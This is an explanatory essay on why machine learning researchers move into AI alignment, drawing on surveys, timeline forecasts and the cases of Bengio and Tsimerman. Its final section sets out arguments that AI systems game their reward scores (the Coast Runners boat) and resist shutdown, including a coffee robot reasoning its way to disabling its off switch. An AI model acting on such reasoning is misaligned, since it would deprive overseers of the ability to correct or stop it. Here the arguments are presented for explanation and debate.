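# Why machine learning researchers switch into alignment work

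## What counts as a switch into alignment, and how can its causes be known?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning researchers design these programs, train them on large collections of text, images or recorded actions, and measure how well they perform. Some work in universities, where careers depend on publications and grants. Others work in companies, including frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Since the mid-2010s, a growing number of people with this training have turned to AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Their reasons interest funders and employers who want more people to make the switch. The reasons also affect how much weight outsiders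 should give these researchers' warnings, since someone who gave up a thriving research programme out of worry may be more credible than someone who switched to get a grant.

### Capabilities, alignment and safety

Most machine learning research is capabilities research, which mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more. A researcher who finds a way to train a language model (a program that learns to predict and produce text) to the same accuracy with half the computing power is doing capabilities work, because the computing power saved can be used to train a stronger model. An alignment researcher might take the finished model and study why it praises bad essays when the user seems proud of them, then change the training so that it gives accurate feedback. The model could already judge the essays, so the alignment researcher's problem is to make its feedback match its judgement.

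AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI. It includes alignment, but also work that would matter even if every model did exactly what its user wanted. For example, researchers test whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and build filters that block such help, because a model could cause harm by obeying its user.

Some work counts as both alignment and capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Researchers developed the method to get systems to do what people want, which makes it alignment research. It also turned language models from text-completers into assistants that people pay for, and a company could fund it for that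 reason alone. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

AI safety also borders on AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. A researcher who switches to studying fairness in hiring software has not moved into alignment.

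Who counts as having moved depends on where an analyst draws these borders. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified papers on the robustness of narrow systems separately from safety, while other analysts who classified overlapping sets of conferences counted robustness as part of safety. A researcher who spent ten years making image classifiers hard to fool and now tries to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers has moved into safety by Silva's definition, but was already working in it by the broader one.

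### Adding a project, redirecting a programme, changing employer

People use "switching to alignment" to describe moves that require researchers to give up very different amounts. A professor of computer vision may take on one student who wants to study deception in language models while the rest of the group continues as before. If the project fails, the professor loses a little time. The same professor may instead redirect the whole programme, which means no longer recruiting vision students, letting old grants lapse, and accepting that for some years much younger researchers will know the literature better. Or a researcher may leave a product team for a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

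A switch, in the strict sense, is a lasting change in a researcher's main topic from other machine learning work to alignment, with or without a change of employer. An academic who already studies alignment does not switch by joining a frontier lab's safety team to continue the same experiments, nor does an engineer who joins a company with a reputation for safety and spends every day making its models faster. Adding an alignment project to other work is not a switch either, though switches often begin that way. The distinction also matters for identifying causes, because an enthusiastic student is reason enough to try a project but would hardly lead a researcher to abandon fifteen years of expertise.

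Some people entered safety straight from university, so the question of why they switched doesn't apply to them. They had no earlier research programme to give up, though their CVs can suggest one. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, holds a master's degree in machine learning and began a doctorate in it, so a publication database might well list him as a machine learning researcher who later turned to safety. But someone gave him a book on the dangers of superintelligence in his first week of university, and he chose the machine learning degrees as preparation.

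Most surveys mix established researchers who switched into alignment with new entrants. A majority of Berg and colleagues' respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had spent two years or more in the field, so many of them must have been new entrants. When respondents in such a sample name a student group or a book as the decisive influence, their answers may describe how undergraduates choose a first career rather than why an established researcher gives one up.

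### When they came, and how many there are

Few researchers moved into alignment before 2020. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, with alignment as its first concern, and 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, puts the full-time workforce of 2017 at a few dozen. Between 2020 and 2022, language models such as GPT-3 gave alignment researchers something to experiment on and gave companies a commercial use for the results, but few papers were published. At ten leading machine learning, language and AI ethics conferences, Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 126 over the next two years combined. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Because conference papers take months to write and review, the first full crop begun after the release would appear in 2024, when the count rose to 580 from 160 the year before. In 2025 it reached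 1,282, or 6.4 percent of all papers accepted at those conferences, up from 0.5 percent in 2020. Two organisations that run training programmes expected about 2,000 people to train as safety research fellows in 2026, more than had worked in the whole field the year before. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged that September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Later counts will be needed to tell whether the episode also moved researchers.

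The best current estimate of the field's size comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and urges people to work on AI risk. It estimates that over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risk from AI in 2025, including those in policy. The underlying count is roughly 1,100 people, about 600 of whom did technical research. This is probably too low, because it adds up the staff of organisations known for safety work and so misses university researchers who never called their work safety research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people who focus on safety inside the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

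The conference papers suggest that a much larger group surrounds this core. Six hundred technical staff, many at companies and nonprofits that don't focus on conference papers, probably did not write 1,282 accepted papers in a year by themselves. More likely, many of the authors are academics and students who added a safety project to other work. The topics are consistent with this explanation. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found across six years, 72 percent concern interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training, all of which a machine learning researcher can take up with familiar tools. Only 28 deal with scheming and deception, the control of misbehaving models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. If this is right, much of the growth since 2023 comes from researchers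 who took up some safety work without switching into alignment, and the rapid growth in papers is poor evidence that career changes grew as quickly.

### Trigger, motive and enabling condition

"Why did you switch?" is ambiguous because it can be about a trigger, a motive or an enabling condition. The trigger is the event after which a researcher began to consider switching. The motive is the researcher's reason for wanting to do alignment work. An enabling condition is something that lets a researcher who wants to switch do so, such as a grant, a job or a mentor.

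An invented career shows how one person can truthfully give all of these answers. Ines has worked on machine translation at a university for eight years. In December 2022 she tries ChatGPT on her own test sentences, and it beats the system her group has been building since 2018. That result is her trigger. It makes her wonder what else she has misjudged, but she does not switch. She reads on and off for a year and comes to believe that companies will soon hand important decisions to systems whose aims nobody can check. Her motive is to help prevent that, but she still does not switch, because she has two doctoral students to supervise until they finish and no money for anything new. In 2024 a foundation offers her a two-year grant, and a former colleague who already works on interpretability agrees to supervise the first project with her. By 2025 nearly all her papers are about alignment.

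A journalist who interviews Ines will probably write about ChatGPT, the foundation will record a successful grant, and her students will hear about unchecked systems. As the story goes, she would still be working on translation if any one of these causes had been missing, so nobody can divide the credit into shares that add up to 100 percent. A survey that makes each respondent tick a single main reason forces that division, and the result depends on which sense of "why" the respondent had in mind.

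The same factor can also play different roles for different people. For Ines the grant was an enabling condition, but for a colleague whose field had run out of funding, it could have been the motive, with the worry about unchecked systems coming later or never. The two moves look identical from outside because the funder, the year and the new topic are the same.

### What researchers report about themselves

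Much of the evidence on these causes is testimony, and the easiest kind to collect is the retrospective survey of people already in the field. Hindsight can distort their answers. Someone who answers in 2026 about a decision made in 2021 knows how events turned out, and may name ChatGPT because people now date other events by it, even if their own doubts began with GPT-3. Dated records, such as grant applications or emails to prospective supervisors, partly correct for this. If they show that a researcher was already moving into alignment in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, then ChatGPT did not start the move, even if the researcher later named it in a survey.

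Respondents also prefer to give reasons that make them look good, such as concern for humanity rather than a doubled salary or a stalled thesis. But this bias need not always produce the noble answer. A frightened professor whose colleagues regard talk of extinction as science fiction may well attribute the switch to intellectual curiosity.

Interviewers can partly address both problems by asking for the order of events, pressing on vague answers, and finding out what offers a person turned down. They can also talk to researchers who have not switched, as Vael Gates did in conversations about the arguments for AI risk. But interviews reach few people, and interviewees can often guess what the interviewer thinks.

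Public statements are more detailed because people write them to have an effect. Hiscott and Hendrycks give the danger of extinction as the reason for Coxon's resignation, while the Associated Press, in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), reported a concern that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Both can be true of one person, but an analyst who could record only one motive would choose "risk arguments" from the first account and "distrust of employers" from the second. Leaving a lab is also not yet a switch into alignment. Researchers who change topic quietly leave no public statement to collect.

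How a survey reaches people matters as much as what it asks them. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all of their respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a standing topic. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 partly to evaluate its own grants, as its grantmaker Asya Bergal explains in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which promotes using evidence to do good, had 19 experts answer one of its surveys and warned readers that the results reflect people whom its experienced staff know well. Similar caution applies to other surveys, because if a funder looks for respondents near the programmes it pays for, those programmes will seem influential even if most switchers elsewhere have never heard of them. These samples will miss a researcher at a chip company who read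 three papers alone and changed topic, and probably also someone who tried alignment for a year and went back.

### What researchers do

Economists and sociologists of science can study behaviour instead of relying on self-report. When a funder announces money for a topic, they compare scientists who could apply with similar scientists who could not, and see who starts publishing on it. A well-designed study can establish that the funding caused scientists to change topics, but it cannot distinguish those who already wanted to change and lacked the means from those who came for the money. It may also count scientists as having changed topics when they have only described their existing research differently in their abstracts.

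Silva used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, then checked the results with a second model. The two agreed in 85 percent of cases on whether the safety or ethics concern that determined a paper's category was one of its real aims. Where they disagreed, a human reader sided with the first model 29 times out of 34. The resulting paper counts are therefore a fair measure of how many authors present their work as safety research, but they don't show why those authors took it up or what they were working on five years earlier.

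### The missing comparison

A more basic problem is that much of the testimony comes only from people who switched. To use invented figures, suppose that 60 of 100 switchers in a survey cite ChatGPT as a reason. If 60 of 100 machine learning researchers who stayed in their old topics were just as impressed by it, the survey result would not explain why one group moved and the other did not.

We can compare a case in which 100 of 10,000 researchers switch with one in which only 20 percent of those who stayed were impressed.

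| Invented case | Reaction to ChatGPT | Researchers | Switched | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of stayers impressed | Impressed | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% |
| 60% of stayers impressed | Not impressed | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |
| 20% of stayers impressed | Impressed | 2,040 | 60 | 2.9% |
| 20% of stayers impressed | Not impressed | 7,960 | 40 | 0.5% |

The switchers give identical answers in both cases, so only the stayers' answers can show whether being impressed goes with switching. In the upper rows, impressed researchers switch at the same rate as the others, and in the lower rows their rate is almost six times as high. Even there, 97 percent of the impressed researchers stayed, so something else must separate the few who moved. The lower rows also wouldn't prove that being impressed caused the switch, because people have a reason to remember ChatGPT in a way that fits their choice,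 as momentous if they changed careers and as a clever product if they didn't.

If ChatGPT's release impressed all researchers equally, it cannot explain who moved into alignment, but it may still explain when they moved. If a thousand researchers already had private worries and the release prompted a tenth of them to act, moves would cluster in the following months, but the survey comparison would show no difference between those who moved and those who stayed. Testing this requires knowing when people moved and checking whether moves were already rising before the release.

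Some studies include both groups, but they have their own limits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people and sorted them into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, which allows some comparison of their beliefs ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe). But a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the beliefs or the job came first. Safety researchers may worry more because worry brought them into the field, or because they now work with worried colleagues.

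Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, made the comparison on a far larger scale. They labelled each of 3.7 million computer scientists by the subfield they published in most each year, recorded a move whenever the label changed, and modelled what distinguished those who moved into AI from the rest. Researchers were most likely to move if they were mid-career and fairly well established, with the probability peaking at about the 82nd percentile of earlier publication output. This counts against the assumption that only beginners, or people with little to lose, change fields. However, the model includes career age, output and time in the field, but not what researchers believed or wanted. Its subfields (AI, systems and theory) are also too broad to capture a move from language-model scaling to alignment, since both are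 within AI, so such moves are not among the 918,862 recorded.

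## How much do jumps in AI capability drive the decision?

When a new AI system does something that researchers expected to take decades, some conclude that dangerous AI could arrive during their careers and that they should work on making it safe. The clearest case is Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal whose research on neural networks, the learning programs behind today's AI, helped make modern language models possible. Bengio read the main argument for AI risk around 2019 and saw the new systems in the winter of 2022–23. Because he encountered them separately, his career allows a comparison of their effects on the same person, which surveys of switchers do not.

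### Bengio in 2019 and in 2023

*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay Bengio wrote in 2023, describes a career that began in 1986 as a search for the principles of intelligence, with little thought for how others might use the results. Around 2019 he reviewed a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He understood Russell's argument that people could lose control of a very capable AI system whose behaviour did not match their intentions, and he became more aware that humanity might be at risk. But he did not change his plans, because human-level AI seemed to him decades to centuries away and he expected society to gain large benefits long before it came. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks "system 2" abilities, a psychologists' term for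 slow, deliberate reasoning.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and took those he found as a sign that deliberate reasoning was still missing. Within a month or two he was impressed anyway, because it had mastered language better than he had expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned visibly better, although OpenAI had probably added little beyond computing power and data. This challenged the argument in his own papers that reasoning would need new ingredients. He had also spent more than two years on a training method that might supply those ingredients, so he had his own reasons to think the remaining gap could close soon. He lowered his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

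He then signed an open letter that asked for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By late August 2023 he had told *Time* that he intended to move towards technical safety research. He has kept working on AI safety since then. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safe AI systems, and he co-wrote a July 2026 briefing on international AI governance in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026).

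The order of events suggests that Bengio's decision depended on both Russell's argument and more capable AI systems. In 2019 he accepted the argument but set it aside as a matter for the distant future. In 2023 he returned to the safety literature because he thought that future was closer. If he had never encountered the argument, he might have seen ChatGPT only as a triumph for his field.

Bengio told Time that he and his mentor Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. If so, they were probably reacting to the same systems. Hinton might still have influenced him by leaving Google that spring to warn about AI, but Bengio had spoken out some weeks earlier, in March. Hinton's case also shows that a capability jump can change a researcher's mind without producing a switch into alignment work, since he chose to speak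 publicly and did not take up alignment research.

Bengio wrote his essay within a year of ChatGPT's release, so his memory of events had little time to change. But he had already taken a public position that his account supports, and the new estimate was not his only concern. He also writes about a 20-month-old grandchild and the pain of suspecting that his life's work might do great harm.

### Why the date matters so much

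A simple formula for the value of switching, V, shows how a change of date could reverse a decision when nothing else has changed:

V = p × H × r − C

Here p is the chance that dangerous AI arrives in time for the researcher's work to matter, H is the harm at stake, and r is the fraction of that harm that one more researcher would prevent on average. C is the value of the expertise, reputation, pay, time and collaborators that the researcher gives up by switching. If V is positive, switching is worth it.

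This example uses invented numbers and measures value in years of the researcher's present work. Suppose the researcher thinks that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing a million such years, and that one more person in alignment would prevent 1/50,000 of that loss, so H × r is 20. Suppose also that switching means giving up the equivalent of five years' work, and that human-level AI, if it comes, has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous.

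| | Distant | Near | Very near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human-level AI within 20 years | 10% | 90% | 90%, half of it in the first two years |
| p, the chance of dangerous AI in time to matter | 5% | 45% | 22.5% |
| p × H × r | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| V | −4 | +4 | −0.5 |

Moving the date from distant to near changes the researcher's better choice from staying to switching, even though the harm, the researcher's talent and the cost stay the same. The two choices are equally good when p is 25 percent. The last column assumes that a newcomer needs two years to become useful. If half of the danger falls within those two years, the newcomer arrives too late to help with that half, and staying is slightly better again. So a jump in capability that makes researchers expect human-level AI almost immediately could discourage them from retraining.

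A researcher has a good reason to discount a danger that is 60 years off, even if it would be as bad as one arriving now. Other people can work on it later, when they know what the dangerous systems look like. Work done today on a machine that nobody can describe may turn out to be useless.

The formula fits Bengio's two decisions, but he probably didn't reason this way. If he had counted the loss of all future generations, H would have been enormous. With H ten times larger than in the table, V is +5 even for the distant date, so he should have switched after reading Russell. He may have thought he could add almost nothing to so remote a problem, but he says he was "somehow looking the other way". A date 5 to 20 years away seems to have made the danger feel real as well as raising its probability.

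### What AI authors expected, from 2016 to 2026

Bengio is a single, unusual case. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, conducted in 2016, in the summer of 2022, and in October 2023, when 2,778 people took part. The 2022 survey came two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, so the three dates separate the effects of the two systems fairly well.

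Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that all occupations are automatable by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
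| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

GPT-3 barely changed these forecasts. Over six years that included its release, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, and the date for full automation moved later. Then, in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT and GPT-4, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on six venues, up from two in 2022, but respondents from the added venues gave similar answers, so a change in who took part is unlikely to explain the shift. Bengio's expectations followed the same pattern. More than two years after GPT-3 became available, he still thought human-level AI might be a century away.

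The forecast dates are less trustworthy than the changes in them from one survey to the next. All tasks and all occupations should become automatable at about the same time, yet respondents in 2023 put the two almost 70 years apart. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. A researcher may not have one settled timeline for a new model to shorten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that people who are optimistic about AI's potential are more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues kept most of their wording the same, though, so these flaws should distort each survey in a similar way.

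Shorter timelines don't seem to push researchers in general towards safety. The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, when timelines barely moved, but by only two points between 2022 and 2023, when timelines shortened much more. After ChatGPT's release, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome also fell, from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent.

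Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument. In 2023, 54 percent called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Bengio held a similar view in 2019. The typical respondent still held this view after the expected date moved thirteen years earlier, perhaps because the new date, 2047, was still 24 years away.

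These results count against the idea that ChatGPT turned AI researchers as a group towards safety. They are weaker evidence about switchers, who are rare. If one author in a hundred cut their timeline estimate from 50 years to 10 and switched to alignment, the survey results would barely change, but the alignment field, which has several hundred technical staff, would grow noticeably. Short timelines and strong fears do go together in some groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, most of whom had at most a few years' experience in AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10 percent. But Epoch AI notes that such views are fairly common in the AI safety community, so many of these people may have come to AI because they were already worried about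 it.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) has the newest expert figures, from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. This panel includes many people who don't build AI, and its definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so the difference between 2050 and Grace and colleagues' 2047 doesn't show that timelines have lengthened.

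The panel is more useful for following the same people over time. Its members had seen nine months of rapid progress since the summer of 2025, but the experts' average rating of AI's expected impact on society by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Of the experts and accomplished amateur forecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11 percent moved down by more than that. Yet progress was already faster than the experts expected. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

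### A mathematician moves in 2026

The largest surprises of 2026 came in mathematics. In May an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a result good enough for a top journal. Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a few days before the world's largest mathematics congress. On 8 September mathematicians using Anthropic and OpenAI models solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. It was the first to be solved in 20 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that, among experts surveyed a year earlier, a quarter put the chance of AI doing this by 2040 at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

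Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might not exist. He had also turned his research towards AI safety, where he hopes proofs can guarantee that systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. The reason he gives is that the stakes are very high and call for a very high level of assurance.

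Jacob Tsimerman is a boundary case, because he did not come from machine learning and his move may not last. Notes to an interview on the podcast TOE describe him as leaving academia "temporarily" for OpenAI's safety team, and grieving as he does so. He announced the move in July. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Rieger, 2026) reports that he thought a machine learning lab was the best place to work on the most important question of our time. By early September he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and become its scientific director. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute has US$10 million in initial funding from Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full semester begins in January 2027.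 Both of his moves were into AI safety, which suggests that he cared more about the problem than about a particular employer.

Tsimerman was worried about AI before the 2026 results, so they cannot have caused his concern in the way a chatbot prompted Bengio's. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all of humanity, and Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* traces his growing concern over a decade. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a programme held in November and December 2025, was based on the observation that many mathematicians wanted to contribute. The 2026 results may still have convinced Tsimerman that time was short.

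Jumps in AI capability probably also made mathematics easier to leave. Tsimerman tells Quanta Magazine that he enjoys solving hard problems and being first, and he doubts that he or many colleagues would want to continue if machines always got there before them. That lowers C in the formula. If leaving means giving up half a year's work instead of five years', V is +0.5 even for the distant date in the table, and a researcher could reasonably switch without changing their timeline. The same could happen to a machine learning researcher whose speciality a new model has made obsolete.

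The medal also makes it harder to tell how much AI progress drove Tsimerman's decision. Mathematicians can win it only before they turn 40, and Tsimerman, who was 38, had spent two years choosing projects that might secure it. He was already concerned about AI in 2025, but he had a strong reason to put off acting on it until he learned in January 2026 that he had won. As a teenager he had retired from mathematics contests after a perfect score because he felt he had nothing left to win, and by the summer of 2026 he was in that position again. In September he told Be Giant that his new institute would be "thrilled to be scooped" if someone else solved the problem first. He loves being first, so this suggests that his worry now outweighs his desire to compete, though founders do tend to say such things at a launch.

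Other leading mathematicians saw the same results and called for changes in how companies and mathematicians use AI. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, reproduced in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They grant that AI can now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics, but object that AI companies treat famous problems as tests to pass, when mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. They want to protect mathematics, its students and its ways of sharing ideas. Yu Deng, a signatory, won the medal in the same year as Tsimerman. The signatories do not urge mathematicians to take up alignment, though signing doesn't prevent anyone from working on AI safety.

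A jump in AI capability can convince people that AI is the most important thing to work on without convincing them to work on its safety. The mathematician Ken Ono, for example, once feared AI and then joined Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI tools to check mathematical proofs, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* with him. His salary is similar to his old one at the University of Virginia, and he has shares in the company, which investors valued at $1.6 billion in 2026.

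### Why the same model moves one researcher and not another

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Bengio and Hinton. He saw the same releases they did but did not join them. According to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines*, he thinks language models complete patterns without understanding the world, and human-level AI will need a different design that learns an internal model of how the world works. Someone who believes this can see a better language model as progress without expecting that approach to reach human-level AI.

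Two reasonable people can see the same advance in AI and reach very different conclusions about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Suppose both begin with a 10 percent belief that it will arrive within 20 years, which is odds of 1 to 9. One thinks a chatbot as fluent as ChatGPT is nine times as likely to appear if human-level AI is that close than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, that person's odds become 9 to 9, or 50 percent, which is the point where switching becomes worthwhile on the numbers in the earlier table. The other thinks such a chatbot is equally likely either way, and so stays at 10 percent.

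Bengio and LeCun differ mainly in how much they thought language models were missing. Bengio, too, had argued in print that neural networks lacked something essential for reasoning, but he saw GPT-4 improve without it and thought his own method might supply what was still missing. LeCun thinks the whole design needs replacing. Bengio suspects that psychology also plays a role, since researchers have reason to prefer comforting arguments, but this cannot settle which of them is right about language models. ChatGPT therefore explains why Bengio switched in 2023 rather than 2019, but not why LeCun did not switch.

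Some researchers also turn to alignment without being shocked by a new model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he said he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment, return to hands-on technical work and be near people who cared about the same topics. He did not mention a new system or a revised timeline. Six months later, Fortune reported his move to a startup founded by Mira Murati.

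### Models that researchers could experiment on

The models released from 2020 to 2023 also changed the work alignment researchers could do. Bengio recalls that when human-level AI seemed far off, he and his colleagues imagined it would work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms. After GPT-4, it seemed that a dangerous future system might resemble one that already existed. Researchers could now ask a model to deceive someone, see whether it did, and test a remedy the same week.

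In the formula, this raises r, the contribution one researcher can make, which can reverse the decision even if the expected date of human-level AI stays the same. In the "distant" column of the table, V turns positive once r grows more than fivefold. A researcher who still expects human-level AI in 2080 could therefore switch after ChatGPT because experimenters could now do alignment work well. Bengio's essay supports both explanations, since he began to expect human-level AI sooner at the same time as he encountered a more familiar kind of system, and he does not say which mattered more.

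The years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT help separate the effect of usable models from that of shorter timelines. Researchers had language models they could experiment on, but expected dates in the 2022 survey were almost the same as in 2016. Silva counted almost twice as many safety papers a year in 2021 and 2022 as in 2020, all finished before ChatGPT appeared. Fear of an early date would not by itself explain this increase. The numbers are small, and the conferences themselves were growing, so this is only modest evidence that usable models attracted researchers before timelines fell.

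The topics researchers chose after 2022 support the same conclusion. A researcher who fears that dangerous AI is ten years off has a strong reason to study scheming models and how to control them, yet papers on these topics are a tiny fraction of those Silva counted. Most authors chose topics they could study with familiar experiments on existing models, and some of those topics also had commercial uses. However, many of these authors had probably not switched in the strict sense, and the expected arrival date of dangerous AI may matter most to people who give up an established research programme, as Bengio did. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask switchers what year they expected human-level AI before and after they moved, since those whose answer never changed must have had some other reason for switching.

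## Can arguments about AI risk change what a researcher works on?

Bengio understood the argument for AI risk about four years before he acted on it, so in his case the argument alone was not enough. Testing whether he was typical would require presenting the case for AI risk to many researchers and following what they did next. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, came close to this in early 2022 in conversations with 97 AI researchers. Gates presented one argument that highly capable AI systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and another that such systems will have a reason to resist shutdown.

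### Why a capable system might pursue the wrong thing

The first argument has four steps:

1. Designers must turn what they want into something a machine can pursue, such as a score that it learns to raise.
2. Human wishes are hard to write down in full, differ between people and change over time, so the score will leave something out.
3. A system that is good at raising the score will sometimes do so in ways its designers would reject.
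4. The more capable the system is, and the more it can do in the world, the more of these ways it can find and the more harm they can cause.

In a talk to computer scientists in June 2022, Gates illustrated the third step with Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted a program that won races but trained it to earn points. It found a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing and circled there collecting them, which earned more points than racing. For the fourth step, Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Someone would have to define exploitation in terms the AI could use, and the AI might use any gap in that definition to make money.

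Researchers who rejected this argument often replied that developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, by testing the boat, seeing it go in circles and changing the score. Engineers handle most faults this way, and a company has good reason to fix a product that ruins its customers. Gates answered that a company can profit from a system that is only roughly aligned, so it may stop well before solving the problem fully. Trial and error also works only if the faults show up in tests or can still be fixed afterwards, and the second argument gives a reason to doubt that they would.

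Other interviewees pointed out that people are imperfectly aligned with one another and get by. Gates replied that most people have little power over others, and that people share a biology and much of their upbringing, whereas a machine's values could be far stranger. The strength of this reply depends on how much power people give AI systems, which Gates's argument does not establish.

### Why it might resist shutdown

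The second argument concerns what a system would do to protect its goal, whatever that goal is:

1. The system has a goal and can plan.
2. It can work out that it will not reach the goal if someone switches it off.
3. Staying on is therefore a useful step towards almost any goal, and the system will tend to take it.
4. If the goal is not quite what people want, they will eventually try to switch the system off or change it, and it will have a reason to stop them.
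5. If it is capable enough to succeed, people cannot correct their mistake.

Stuart Russell argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will press its off switch first, its expected score is 0.9. Disabling the switch raises that to 1, so the robot would prefer to disable it even without any fear of death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Self-preservation, resources and self-improvement help with almost any final goal, so systems with very different goals would pursue them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) connects this to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If that thesis were false,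 a sufficiently intelligent robot might realise that delivering coffee doesn't justify resisting shutdown.

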